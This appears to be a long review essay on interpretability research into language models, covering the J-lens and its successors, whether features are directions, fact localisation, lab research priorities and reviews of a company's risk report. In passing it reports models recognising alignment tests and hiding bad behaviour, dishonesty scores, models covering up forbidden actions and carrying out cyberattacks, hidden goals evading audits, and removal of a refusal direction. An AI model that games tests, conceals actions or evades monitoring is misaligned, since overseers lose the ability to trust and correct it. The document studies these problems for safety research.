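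In people, a stimulus enters awareness through ignition, a sudden jump in activity once the stimulus passes a threshold. The draft that Dehaene and Naccache first read had not shown ignition in the model, so they proposed an experiment, and Anthropic's team added a version of it. The team replaced the name of a country in ordinary sentences with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache consider this encouraging but say ignition has still not been fully demonstrated.

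They also note that 25 active concepts are far more than the three or four items people can hold in working memory, although the list experiment reduces this gap. In their theory, the brain's workspace has its own neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with the model's other computations. Brain activity also loops back and sustains itself, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token and can return to a result only through the text and its stored activations.

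### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it has none for a concept whose name takes several tokens. When the model read the emails about the affair, "blackmail" appeared only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative by averaging activations just before a chosen word would appear. It could detect "blackmail" directly, and swapping its Tchaikovsky and Beethoven directions changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance, and it sometimes skips to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

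The tokenizer therefore partly determines what the lens can find. Nanda and two colleagues reproduced several of the paper's results on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. Some tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might come from a story or a song. Subtracting their directions made the model worse at working out the context. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a model whose vocabulary lacks such phrases could have a similar state that the lens would miss.

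In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens fails there. The experiment with blended countries gives some support to the first explanation, because the activations, measured without the lens, began to settle on one country at about the depth where readouts become clear. But *R-lens* reports that calculating the Jacobian differently gives clearer readouts in early layers and reveals relevant concepts that the J-lens missed, so at least some of the noise came from the J-lens itself.

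In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a further improvement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in a text produce very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. The new method groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. It also adopts the R-lens calculation and filters out irrelevant words. In the researchers' tests, it revealed the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

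The J-lens may also work poorly on small models. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested. This result alone is weak evidence against the J-lens, since the original paper also found it worse at predicting a model's next token. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task where it should have done better. Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and say they don't know whether small ones have a workspace.

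Nanda expects false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them. A reader who commented on the review had tested the lens as a way to detect hints that a model used but did not mention. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

### Does the lens find words because it can find nothing else?

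The J-lens can return only words, and by construction its directions make the model more likely to say them. It is therefore unsurprising that the lens finds words, or that changing them changes the model's reports. Researchers risk circular reasoning, as in the experimenter's regress, if they judge the lens by whether it reveals verbal thoughts and then cite those thoughts as evidence of how models reason.

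The swap showed that "spider" affects whether a model answers 8 or 6, which the construction alone does not guarantee. But the "spider" direction might happen to contain some of the direction for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" to find the number. Nanda finds this convincing for the paper's results, but on some prompts in Qwen the two swaps worked about equally well.

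The experiments that best address the worry start from representations found without the lens. For two-step questions, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unstated concept, such as China, and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then used the lens to split the result into a J-space part, which held about 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. They did much the same for the experiment in which the model names an item it has chosen. The table gives the share of swaps that succeeded. A swap counted as a success if the new item was in the top five when the model named its choice, or if the new answer came first on the two-step questions.

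| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The J-space seems to be more than the portion that the lens happens to see, because the much larger remainder had less effect. The remainder's 28% effect on two-step questions is substantial, but most of it disappeared when the team held the J-space part fixed. This suggests that later layers normally convert the remainder into a form the model can put into words before they use it.

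The last row has another possible explanation. Holding the J-space part at its original value leaves the old concept active there, so the model receives two conflicting signals. The result shows that the J-space signal overrides the other one, but not that the remainder would be useless if the J-space carried no signal.

Multi-step arithmetic provides a second check. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Nanda points out that concept directions calculated without the lens, from average differences in activations, were effective at the same depths.

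The paper also tests the prediction that, if silent reasoning uses what a model could say, training that changes what it would say should change how it acts. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that cited ethical principles. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the untrained model. Nanda considers this weak support for the workspace claim, since other theories would also predict that such training helps. Removing the directions makes the result more specific by connecting the improvement to them.

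All these experiments involve ideas that have names. They are evidence that when a middle step has a short name, the model often reasons through a representation it could put into words. They can't show that reasoning in general works this way, because the lens can't detect a step that no word or phrase describes. A fairer test would give a model a puzzle whose middle step has no name, find the step's representation by another method, and check whether suppressing the J-space still stops the model from solving the puzzle.

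The division between automatic and flexible tasks needs an independent test too. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. Dehaene and Naccache propose borrowing tests from research on people, where psychologists have already established which tasks require awareness. For instance, people can learn to associate two overlapping signals without being aware of it, but they need awareness if a second or two separates the signals. In a preliminary version of this test for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Without the J-space, Claude could still predict the last word when the two were adjacent, but it did worse when other words came between them.

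## How confident to be in present beliefs about model internals

The view that neurons are unreadable seemed settled in 2024 and was in serious doubt by the end of 2026. The beliefs now replacing it could fail in turn, and the history of science offers an argument that they probably will:

1. New instruments have often overturned settled views about structures that nobody could see.
2. Beliefs about the inside of neural networks are views of this kind.
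3. Researchers should therefore have little confidence in them.

### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers have argued over a more general version of this question for decades. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that explained and predicted things well in their day but that scientists now reject, including phlogiston, the caloric theory of heat and the aether. He argued that if so many successful theories were false, the success of present theories is a poor reason to believe they are true. This argument became known as the pessimistic induction.

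Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists accept the best explanation they have thought of, and that in the past the explanation that later won out was often one nobody had yet conceived. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. The same thing happened on a small scale with Othello-GPT. The researchers who concluded that the model had no simple linear representation of the board had not thought of labelling discs as "mine" and "yours".

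Ludwig Fahrbach replied in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011) that Laudan's examples come from the wrong period. The yearly output of science has grown exponentially, doubling every 15 to 20 years. If it doubles every T years, the share of all scientific work done in the last t years is

1 − 2^(−t/T)

If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, seven eighths of all the work done up to 2010 was done after 1950. Most of the failed theories on Laudan's list had been rejected long before 1950, while the best theories of 1950 have largely survived. An induction over the history of science, weighted by the amount of work done, would therefore predict that today's best theories will largely survive too.

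The weakness in Fahrbach's reply is that a paper can assume a theory without testing it. Physicists published a great deal while they assumed parity conservation, and none of it tested the assumption for the weak force. In any case, the reply doesn't justify confidence in current theories of model internals. If the interpretability literature doubles every year, three quarters of it is less than two years old, but those two years include the disappointment with sparse autoencoders and the dispute over neurons. Atomic theory has held through a long period of intense work, and nobody can yet say the same of a theory of model internals.

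### The missing count of confirmations

The claim that settled views have often fallen needs a denominator. Scientific American's history of changed minds collects reversals, as such histories do, and nobody seems to have compiled the settled views that a new instrument tested and left standing. Let R be the number of reversals and C the number of confirmations, and suppose that historians remember every reversal but only a fraction m of the confirmations. The rate of reversal then appears to be

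R / (R + mC)

If new instruments overturned 10 views out of 100 and people remember one confirmation in 20, the apparent rate is 10/14.5, or 69%.

One confirmation that people do remember is about nerve cells. In 1873 Camillo Golgi found that treating brain tissue with potassium dichromate and then silver nitrate turned a few cells entirely black and left their neighbours clear. He believed that the cells' long fibres fused into one continuous net. From 1887 Santiago Ramón y Cajal used an improved version of the stain, often on embryos and young animals, whose fibres do not yet have the fatty sheath that blocks it. Cajal concluded that each nerve cell is separate and only touches others. The two men shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to attack Cajal's view.

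The stain could not settle the matter because the gap between two nerve cells is typically about 20 nanometres wide, roughly a tenth of the smallest distance an ordinary light microscope can resolve. In the 1950s, improved electron microscopes showed the gap, with a complete membrane on each side. The images confirmed Cajal's view, which by then had been standard for decades.

The confirmation has exceptions, though specialists did not have to abandon the general claim. Some nerve cells connect through channels that let electric current pass directly between them, and in 2023 researchers reported that part of the nerve net of a comb jelly, a simple marine animal, is continuous.

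Cajal's view, unlike the belief in parity, had support that didn't depend on the stain, and people could have noticed this beforehand. Studies of embryos had shown fibres growing out of single cells, and when a nerve cell was injured, the damage often stopped at that cell's boundary. The electron microscope, which confirmed Cajal's view in the 1950s, also led biologists in that decade to describe the mesosome, which for years had little support from anything except chemically fixed cells.

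A historical rate of reversal is only a starting point. Suppose that 40% of settled views about hidden structure are eventually overturned, so a randomly chosen one has a 60% chance of being right. If the view then passes a test that 90% of true views and 10% of false ones would pass, its probability rises to 93%. Past reversals are therefore a strong reason to doubt beliefs that nobody has tested in this way, but give little reason to doubt beliefs that have passed such a test.

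### Complete access to a changing object

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Golgi and Cajal argued over a gap that neither could see, whereas two researchers who disagree about a neuron in a network can record it on the same text, switch it off and compare results the same afternoon.

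This access makes errors easier to find, and there is some evidence of this in practice. Researchers corrected the interpretation of Othello-GPT within about a year, while Viking's null result misled people for three decades. But researchers still have to think of the right hypothesis, so Stanford's worry remains.

Biologists also have the advantage, which Potts's comparison leaves out, of studying much the same bacteria today as in 1950. Companies replace their leading language models every few months, and interpretability studies lag behind. Several of the main studies of 2026 still examined Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The instruments change quickly too. Anthropic published the J-lens in 2026, and by October Ayonrinde and Lindsey were presenting its successor.

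A true belief about models can become false when the models change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who believed in 2025 that difficult reasoning mostly shows up in the text may have been right about the models of 2025. None of the reversals in the Amazon or on Mars happened this way, so this is a separate reason for caution from the historical argument, and it applies even to well-tested beliefs.

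### Concepts as directions

Many interpretability tools rely on the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. People use this idea to make a modest claim, that researchers can read and change many concepts through directions, and a much stronger one, that every feature is a single direction.

Much evidence supports the modest claim. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction changed which moves Othello-GPT predicted as legal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Removing one direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

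Directions have also been useful on a commercial model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this task. The essay acknowledges that side effects of the subtraction might have raised the rate by themselves.

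The claim that every feature is a single direction has been tested less than it seems, because probes, lenses and learned dictionaries all look for directions. Still, the best-known counterexample came from learned dictionaries. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped dictionary entries into 1,000 clusters and looked for clusters whose activations formed a shape that could not be split into independent single directions. Two of the clearest were circles, one for the days of the week and one for the months.

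A circle suits the calendar better than a line does. On a line, Monday and Sunday are at opposite ends although they are neighbours in time. On a circle, day k (with Monday as 0) has the angle θₖ = 360° × k/7 and the position

(x, y) = (cos θₖ, sin θₖ)

and adding n days means rotating by n sevenths of a turn. Two days after Saturday, which is day 5, is day 7, and the rotation has come back round to Monday.

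This does not make the representation unreadable to a linear probe. To test for day k, a probe can compute the weighted sum

x cos θₖ + y sin θₖ = cos(θ − θₖ)

where θ is the angle of the activation. The sum is 1 for the right day and 0.62 for the days on either side. So the circle counts against the claim that each feature has one dimension, and leaves intact the claim that weighted sums can recover it.

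Engels and colleagues next tested whether models use the circles, with 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Changing the circular part of the activations changed the answers of two larger models. GPT-2 also had the circles but could hardly solve the problems, so the circles alone are not evidence that a model can solve them. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) weaken the case further in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, arguing that Llama solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition, even though it represents the days in a circle.

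Drawing a circle through seven points, one for each day of the week, can also lead people to believe that the positions between them mean something, such as Monday evening. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along it in equal steps at an early layer. The steps hardly affected later layers near each day but had a large and sudden effect between days, as if the model were switching from one state to another.

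They then looked for inputs that might place activations in the gaps between days. In sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", the time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3° round the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. When the team moved an activation halfway to the next day, the model's prediction of when a train would leave changed by about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When the day was uncertain, as with a flight that leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre rather than into the gap between them.

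An earlier study found smooth changes along the same kind of curve, but it moved the activations close to the output, where later layers had little chance to turn a gradual change into a sudden one. Gupta and colleagues note that words for the days account for a substantial part of the pattern they found. They also chose a concept with only seven values, so a continuous one such as colour may behave differently.

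In two years, researchers have described the weekday circle first as a counterexample, then as a continuous ring, and most recently as seven separate states. The measurements have been reproducible throughout, and the seven averages do lie in a circle in calendar order. The revisions concerned what the shape means and whether the model calculates with it. A researcher can be confident of the modest claim about directions, should reject the sweeping one, and should expect accounts of curved features to keep changing.

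### Facts in particular layers

The belief that a model stores each fact in a particular place began with better experimental support than most beliefs in the field. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered correctly, then restored the original activation at one position and layer at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back.

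Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLP blocks in the middle layers contributed much more than attention did. The team concluded that these blocks store facts about the subject.

To test this, they edited one of the blocks. Let k be the list of neuron activations that "Eiffel Tower" produces in the block, and v the output vector that would lead the model to answer "Rome". The block normally outputs W₂k. In simplified form, the edit replaces the table W₂ with

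W₂′ = W₂ + (v − W₂k)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new table by k gives v. For any list of activations perpendicular to k, the added term is zero, so the output stays the same. The published method, ROME, adjusts this formula to disturb other facts as little as possible. After the edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome in many prompts worded differently from the one used for the edit.

The results of tracing and editing seemed to agree, which persuaded many people. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this agreement fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If tracing finds where a fact is, editing should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it did not, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little effect. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results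 did, and for most kinds of edit the tracing results added almost nothing to the prediction.

The structure of a transformer helps to explain this. The residual stream is a running total, so restoring it at layer 15 restores everything that layers 1 to 15 have written. A large effect there shows that the information has arrived by layer 15, but it could have come from any earlier layer. When the 2022 team restored the MLP blocks separately, they did so ten layers at a time, which narrows the location only to a fifth of the network. A successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored either. A vector added at one layer stays in the stream for all later layers to read, so it can override the fact without changing the weights that supplied it.

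Later research has mostly replaced the single location with a sequence of steps. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that early MLP blocks add many attributes of a subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers picks out the one needed to answer the question. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which also counts against a single location.

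Localisation may still be useful if researchers look for the right components. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited the components that look a fact up, instead of those with the largest effect on the output. These edits held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. This suggests that Hase and colleagues' results count against one method of finding facts, and the inference drawn from it, more than against the idea that some layers matter more than others for recall.

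The episode is a reason to be cautious about interventions, which usually count as the strongest evidence in this field. Meng and colleagues intervened twice, and both interventions worked, but neither showed whether they had found where the model stores a fact or only a place where someone can override it.

### Rating the beliefs

Four questions help separate beliefs like Cajal's from beliefs like parity. Have methods with different weaknesses supported the belief? Did those methods pass tests on cases with a known answer? Did interventions distinguish the belief from its rivals? Does it hold in more than a few models? The table applies these questions to the two beliefs above, each in a strong and a weak form, and to three others. The last column gives a judgement of how likely each claim, as worded, is to be true of current large language models.

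| Belief | Different methods | Known cases | Interventions | Range of models | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read and change many concepts through directions | Several, though all use activations | Othello board | Many, mostly successful | Wide | 95% |
| Every feature is a single direction | Mostly tools that assume it | Few | Calendar circles count against it | Several small models | Under 5% |
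| Early and middle layers do most of the work of recalling facts about a subject | Tracing, blocking attention, editing | Few | Support it, but not precisely | Mostly older open models | 80% |
| Each fact is in one identifiable layer | Tracing and editing disagree | None | Count against it | Mostly older open models | 5% |
| Most strong neuron activations have one main job | Inputs, outputs, replacement by predictions | False-alarm rate unknown | Partly successful | A few open models | 70% |
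| Models sometimes choose a rhyme before writing the line | Attribution graphs, J-lens | None | Changed the whole line | Several Claude models | 95% |
| Current audits would usually find a serious hidden goal that nobody planted | Conversation and internal readings | Planted goals only | Sometimes misled the auditor | Few | 25% |

The confidence figure for neurons could change quickly once someone measures the labelling procedure's false-alarm rate. Planning gets a high figure because the claim is only that models sometimes plan when writing verse. Auditors have a respectable record of finding hidden goals in models that researchers modified on purpose, but narrow training leaves traces that ordinary training may not.

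Nearly all the variation in the last column comes from how much each sentence claims. The beliefs about "many concepts" and "every feature" concern the same subject and rest on largely the same evidence, but they are at opposite ends of the scale. Potts recommends judging interpretability claim by claim instead of dismissing the field, and the same advice applies to trusting it. Having low confidence in all beliefs about model internals would be wrong for at least two rows of the table.

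The known-cases column has the fewest entries, and the argument from past reversals is strongest there. A new instrument with a good record on known cases could still substantially change several of the middle figures.

### How laboratories have changed course

Research teams have to decide what to work on before these questions are settled. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering neural networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team was disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. It listed obstacles such as superposition, the persistent errors of learned dictionaries, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one part.

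The main change is in how the team measures progress. Each project should have a proxy task, an objective test whose result bears on a real safety problem, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that, in hindsight, this taught the team little about whether the features were any good. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with ordinary probes that led it to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The essay also advises researchers to try the simplest method first, including just asking the model.

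This is a sensible way to work when theories of model internals may not last. Knowing that a subtraction raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour to 8% is useful even to someone who doubts that features are directions. But one commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay objected that plans to have an impact within ten years steer people away from important discoveries, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The objection has some force because proxy tasks are good at exposing bad ideas but do not generate the ideas nobody has thought of, which is Stanford's problem. The team does leave room for exploration, though it aims to explore for at most two weeks at a time before looking for a task that can check the result.

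Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The priorities include catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal and finding the causes of incidents, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

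The reasons differ from DeepMind's. Lindsey stresses that the need has become urgent, since models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. The announcement came weeks after Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's study, in which neurons rarely added two unrelated concepts at once. Readable neurons remove one obstacle to a complete account of a model, but the team evidently did not see this as reason enough to make that account its main goal again.

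OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have been attracted to the research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A company can reasonably invest in a result with a 70% chance of being right, or a much lower chance, if the payoff is large enough, so OpenAI's interest is not further evidence for the result.

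Potts wrote in August 2025 that interpretability had no safety success story. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it without any published analysis of its internals. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a partial answer. Still, anyone responsible for judging a model's risk would probably follow Potts's suggestion to rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing of behaviour for now and to invest in interpretability for when such testing starts to fail.

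### What an audit can rule out

Companies already have to make such judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Its four arguments draw on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour into models, the training these models received, and an assessment of the models themselves. The report rates each argument, taken separately, as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

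The errors in these four moderate arguments are probably not independent, so the arguments may not add up to a strong one. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the audits of those models would have found a problem, and the current assessment relies on similar audits. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could affect both sets of audits. Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

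METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

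Jurkovic and colleagues had limited evidence themselves. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After reading examples omitted from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

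Doubt about an audit's ability to detect problems matters even if nobody knows the true detection rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious problem, and the audit is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of finding it. A clean result lowers the chance of a problem to about 5%. If the audit were known to have the 90% detection rate, a clean result would lower it to about 1%.

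An assurance that rests on models' limited capability also stops holding as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research. METR had access to much more of Anthropic's private data for this review. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
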